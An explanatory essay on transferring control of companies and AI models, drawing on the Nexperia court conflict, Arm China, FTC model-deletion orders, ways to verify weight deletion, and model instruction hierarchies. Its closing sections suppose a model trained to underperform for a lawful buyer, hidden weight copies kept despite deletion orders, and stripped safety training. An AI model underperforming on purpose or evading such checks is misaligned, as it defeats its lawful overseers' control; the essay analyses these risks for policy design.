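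On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). He believed Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving production equipment, money and technology to a foreign company Zhang controlled. The order let the minister block or reverse harmful company decisions. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* describes it as a one-year ban on changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel.

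Karremans's order let the Dutch state supervise the company and stop its decisions while normal production continued, and he told parliament that news reports were wrong to say the state had taken control (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025)). Control did move a week later, but by another route.

On 1 October several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a business division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to open an inquiry. On 7 October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator.

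The court denies that its measures were expropriation. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the shares and has only lost its majority of the votes for the duration of the case, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*. Yuching kept one share so that it could attend shareholder meetings and receive information. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and left the temporary measures in place, and they have now lasted 14 months.

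The minister, Karremans, suspended his order on 19 November to help the talks along, after China began to allow chip exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites again. China had restricted those exports on 4 October, and some customers had to stop production for lack of chips. Nexperia still had to tell Karremans about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. The court's measures didn't depend on his order, so Wingtech didn't get its votes back.

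### The Chinese unit refuses

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where other plants cut them into chips, which they package and test. Before the dispute, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

In October 2025 the managers of Nexperia's Chinese unit told staff they could refuse outside instructions, including any sent through company email, unless the unit's legal representative had authorised them (AFP's *Nexperia tells Chinese staff to ignore orders from Dutch HQ*). In China, a company's legal representative is the person officially registered to act for it.

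Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit then clashed over money and computers. In *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters accused the unit of taking company seals, opening unauthorised bank accounts and telling customers to pay into them. It later said that the unit's managers had ordered staff to remove hard disks from laptops and move more than 100 machines to a different network (Nexperia, 2026). The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had cut off its IT access and stopped it from resuming production. Headquarters acknowledged taking "protective IT measures" but denied locking any manufacturing system.

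Each half needed the other to make finished chips in the usual way. This gave both a reason to settle, but they looked for replacements instead. The Chinese unit found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, and headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines.

### Two courts with opposite orders

Wingtech sued Nexperia and three of its executives in Dongguan in May 2026, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). In August the court there froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese businesses until August 2029, according to Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*. On 2 November it also barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling or transferring shares, assets or intellectual property. The penalty is 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) a day, according to ABC Color's *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia*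 (2026).

The Amsterdam court issued a conflicting order nine days later, telling Wingtech, Zhang and the Chinese unit to stop interfering with Nexperia's business and with the officials the court had appointed. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that Wingtech must withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and may not use the 2 November ruling to stop Nexperia from selling assets. The penalty for most violations is €5 million each or €5 million a day, up to €100 million for each obligation and €300 million in total. A party that ignored one daily obligation would reach the €100 million cap in 20 days and owe no further penalties under that obligation.

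Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The Dutch court can still punish Wingtech through its assets and business in Europe, but a manager in Dongguan who obeyed the court might be violating a Chinese order.

The officials who run Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and become a minority owner of the rest, a proposal it rejected as expropriation. The officials deny that they are currently preparing a majority sale or trying to divide the company. They say the Chinese subsidiaries have in effect already separated and that Wingtech controls them. Nexperia's accounts support this. The company recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, though its revenue held steady at $2.04 billion,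 according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026).

The Amsterdam court took a week to transfer the voting rights, but more than a year later its order still hasn't changed who controls the Chinese factories. An AI developer with a research office and a copy of its weights in a second country could split in the same way, though each half would have a complete working model from the first day.

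### Arm China and the company seal

Arm, the British chip designer, had a similar problem without a government order. In 2018 it sold 51% of its Chinese business to local investors and kept 49%. In June 2020 the board of the joint venture, Arm China, voted 7 to 1 to dismiss its chief executive, Allen Wu, over alleged conflicts of interest.

After Arm China's board dismissed Wu, he ran the business for almost two more years. He was still the company's registered legal representative and had its seal, the stamp that Chinese companies use to sign contracts and official forms. The board needed the seal to replace him, because changing the representative normally requires a stamped form. Arm could have stopped supplying designs to Arm China, but it relied on the company for its sales in China.

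The dispute shifted in Arm's favor in April 2022, when authorities in Shenzhen registered a new legal representative. The board had always had the votes, but it had lacked the local registry's recognition. Nexperia's Dutch managers are in a weaker position than Arm was, because Chinese courts have so far given Wingtech much of what it asked for.

Northgate's nearest equivalent to a seal is the administrator account that controls the servers. If the servers belong to a cloud company, that company can recognise the receiver and reset the account, much as the Shenzhen authorities replaced Arm China's representative. But if Northgate encrypted the weights with a key that only two employees have, nobody else can issue a replacement key.

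### Orders to delete a model

The FTC has already ordered companies to destroy models they had built on data they shouldn't have had or used, so that the companies wouldn't keep the benefit.

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used some customers' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about facial recognition and had kept photos after promising to delete them when people closed their accounts. The 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos within 30 days and to delete any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos within 90 days. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of its users' photos or videos.

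Later orders had similar terms. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete the images from its facial recognition system and anything developed from them. It also had to tell outside companies holding this material to delete it, a requirement relevant to any model with copies at a cloud host.

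To show that it had complied, Everalbum sent the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury. The order didn't require an outside expert to search the company's servers. A false statement would have been a crime, and breaking the order could have led to large civil penalties. A sworn statement may be enough from a company that wants to stay in business and has a newer model anyway. It is much weaker protection against someone who wants to keep a frontier model, as Google found when Linwei Ding falsely swore that he had deleted its files.

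### Proving that no copy remains

Delivery is easy to check, and one successful check is enough. Northgate can record a hash of the weights, which is a short code computed from the whole file that changes if any number in the file changes. The buyer computes the hash of the file it receives, compares the two codes and runs some test questions on the model.

No search can rule out a hidden copy, but a monitor can make one less likely by collecting several kinds of evidence:

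- a list of every place where the weights have been, compared with backup schedules and the cloud host's records
- logs of who opened or moved the files, kept where Northgate's staff couldn't edit them
- proof that special security hardware created the decryption keys, never released them and has now destroyed them
- sworn statements from everyone who had access.

Proof that the keys are gone is the best evidence on this list, because without them any forgotten encrypted copies can't be decrypted either. But the weights have to be decrypted to run, and the monitor needs logs to show that nobody copied them while they were decrypted. If Northgate never kept those logs, a monitor who arrives after the order can't recreate them.

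Northgate could also delete the file and keep a model nearly as good, such as a fine-tuned version or a smaller model trained on the original's answers. Neither would match the original's hash. The Everalbum order dealt with a similar problem by covering both the photos and what the company had developed from them. An order against Northgate would need a definition at least as broad.

Since the buyer can't be certain that no copy remains, it should make cheating expensive. It could hold back part of the price for two years and keep it if a copy turns up. Secret questions that only Northgate's model answers in certain odd ways could help identify a copy offered to the public, but they wouldn't catch one that a company used only on its own computers. A hidden copy that can assist with cyberattacks may stay dangerous long after customers lose interest in the model.

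### What an order can get from the staff

Courts have long refused to order people to work for a particular employer. In *Lumley v. Wagner* (1852), a London judge stopped the singer Johanna Wagner from performing at a rival theatre but wouldn't order her to sing at the one that had hired her. In the United States, the Thirteenth Amendment also forbids involuntary servitude.

A judge can still order Northgate's engineers to hand over passwords and documents, leave the systems intact, and testify about where the weights are. Their confidentiality duties continue after they resign. But these obligations don't make the engineers explain why the last training run worked or care whether the next one succeeds.

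In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of such a lab, imagines a government takeover. At first nobody resigns, but people stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and a modified model that the government demands takes twice as long as usual to build. Then three or four essential researchers leave within a month, probably starting with those who work on alignment, and managers have to reorganise their teams. Investors and customers notice, which makes it harder to pay for chips and keep the remaining staff.

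On this account, a model falls behind the frontier within about three months and may be less capable than what skilled hobbyists can run at home within a year, so the government ends up controlling an outdated laboratory.

The scenario is invented, and every step in it makes the next one worse. A real government could offer large bonuses, leave the managers alone or find researchers who support its aims. jhallard accepts that many military uses need a reliable model more than the newest one. The essay also describes coding models that already speed up the laboratories' work, and if models take over more of that work, a new owner will need fewer of the people who might leave. But the basic concern about staff leaving is sound, since OpenAI's staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to resign.

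Delay costs the new owner money even if everybody stays. If the transfer takes Northgate's model offline for the first six months, the owner loses at least half of the $300 million the model was due to earn in its first year. A handover as slow as Arm China's would cost the owner most of the model's value.

### Whose instructions the model accepts

Developers also train their models to give some people's instructions priority over others'. The 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put OpenAI's own rules first, then those of the businesses that build on its models, then users' requests. This ranking rests on the assumption that the right people are running OpenAI.

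Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives Anthropic's official decision-making processes the last word on safety. Anthropic's reason is that current laws and norms make it responsible for Claude, not that it claims special wisdom. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it shouldn't deceive or sabotage anyone, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

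After a share sale, these rules would mostly apply as before, because Anthropic would remain the same company and its new directors would control its official processes. An asset sale is harder because Claude would be running on another company's servers and receiving instructions from people who said they had bought it, as a thief would also say. The constitution tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for Anthropic, and Claude can't contact the court to confirm the sale.

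A contested transfer would be worse. Suppose one copy of a model were running in Amsterdam and another in Dongguan, and each city's court had forbidden what the other required. A rule to follow the law wouldn't settle which court the model should obey. If the model became passive, it would avoid taking sides but would also cut off customers uninvolved in the dispute. Letting the model decide which owner was legitimate would give it a veto over courts, which seems a bad idea even if it judged well.

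In practice, whoever has the weights can retrain the model. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200. Rules about legitimate authority might slow down a thief who doesn't know how to retrain a model, but they can't settle a dispute between two well-equipped companies.

Before the handover, a hostile team at Northgate could also train the model to treat a lawful buyer as a thief, or to work slightly worse for that buyer. The order should therefore forbid any change to the weights from the day the case begins, and the court should have an independent monitor record a hash of the weights that day.
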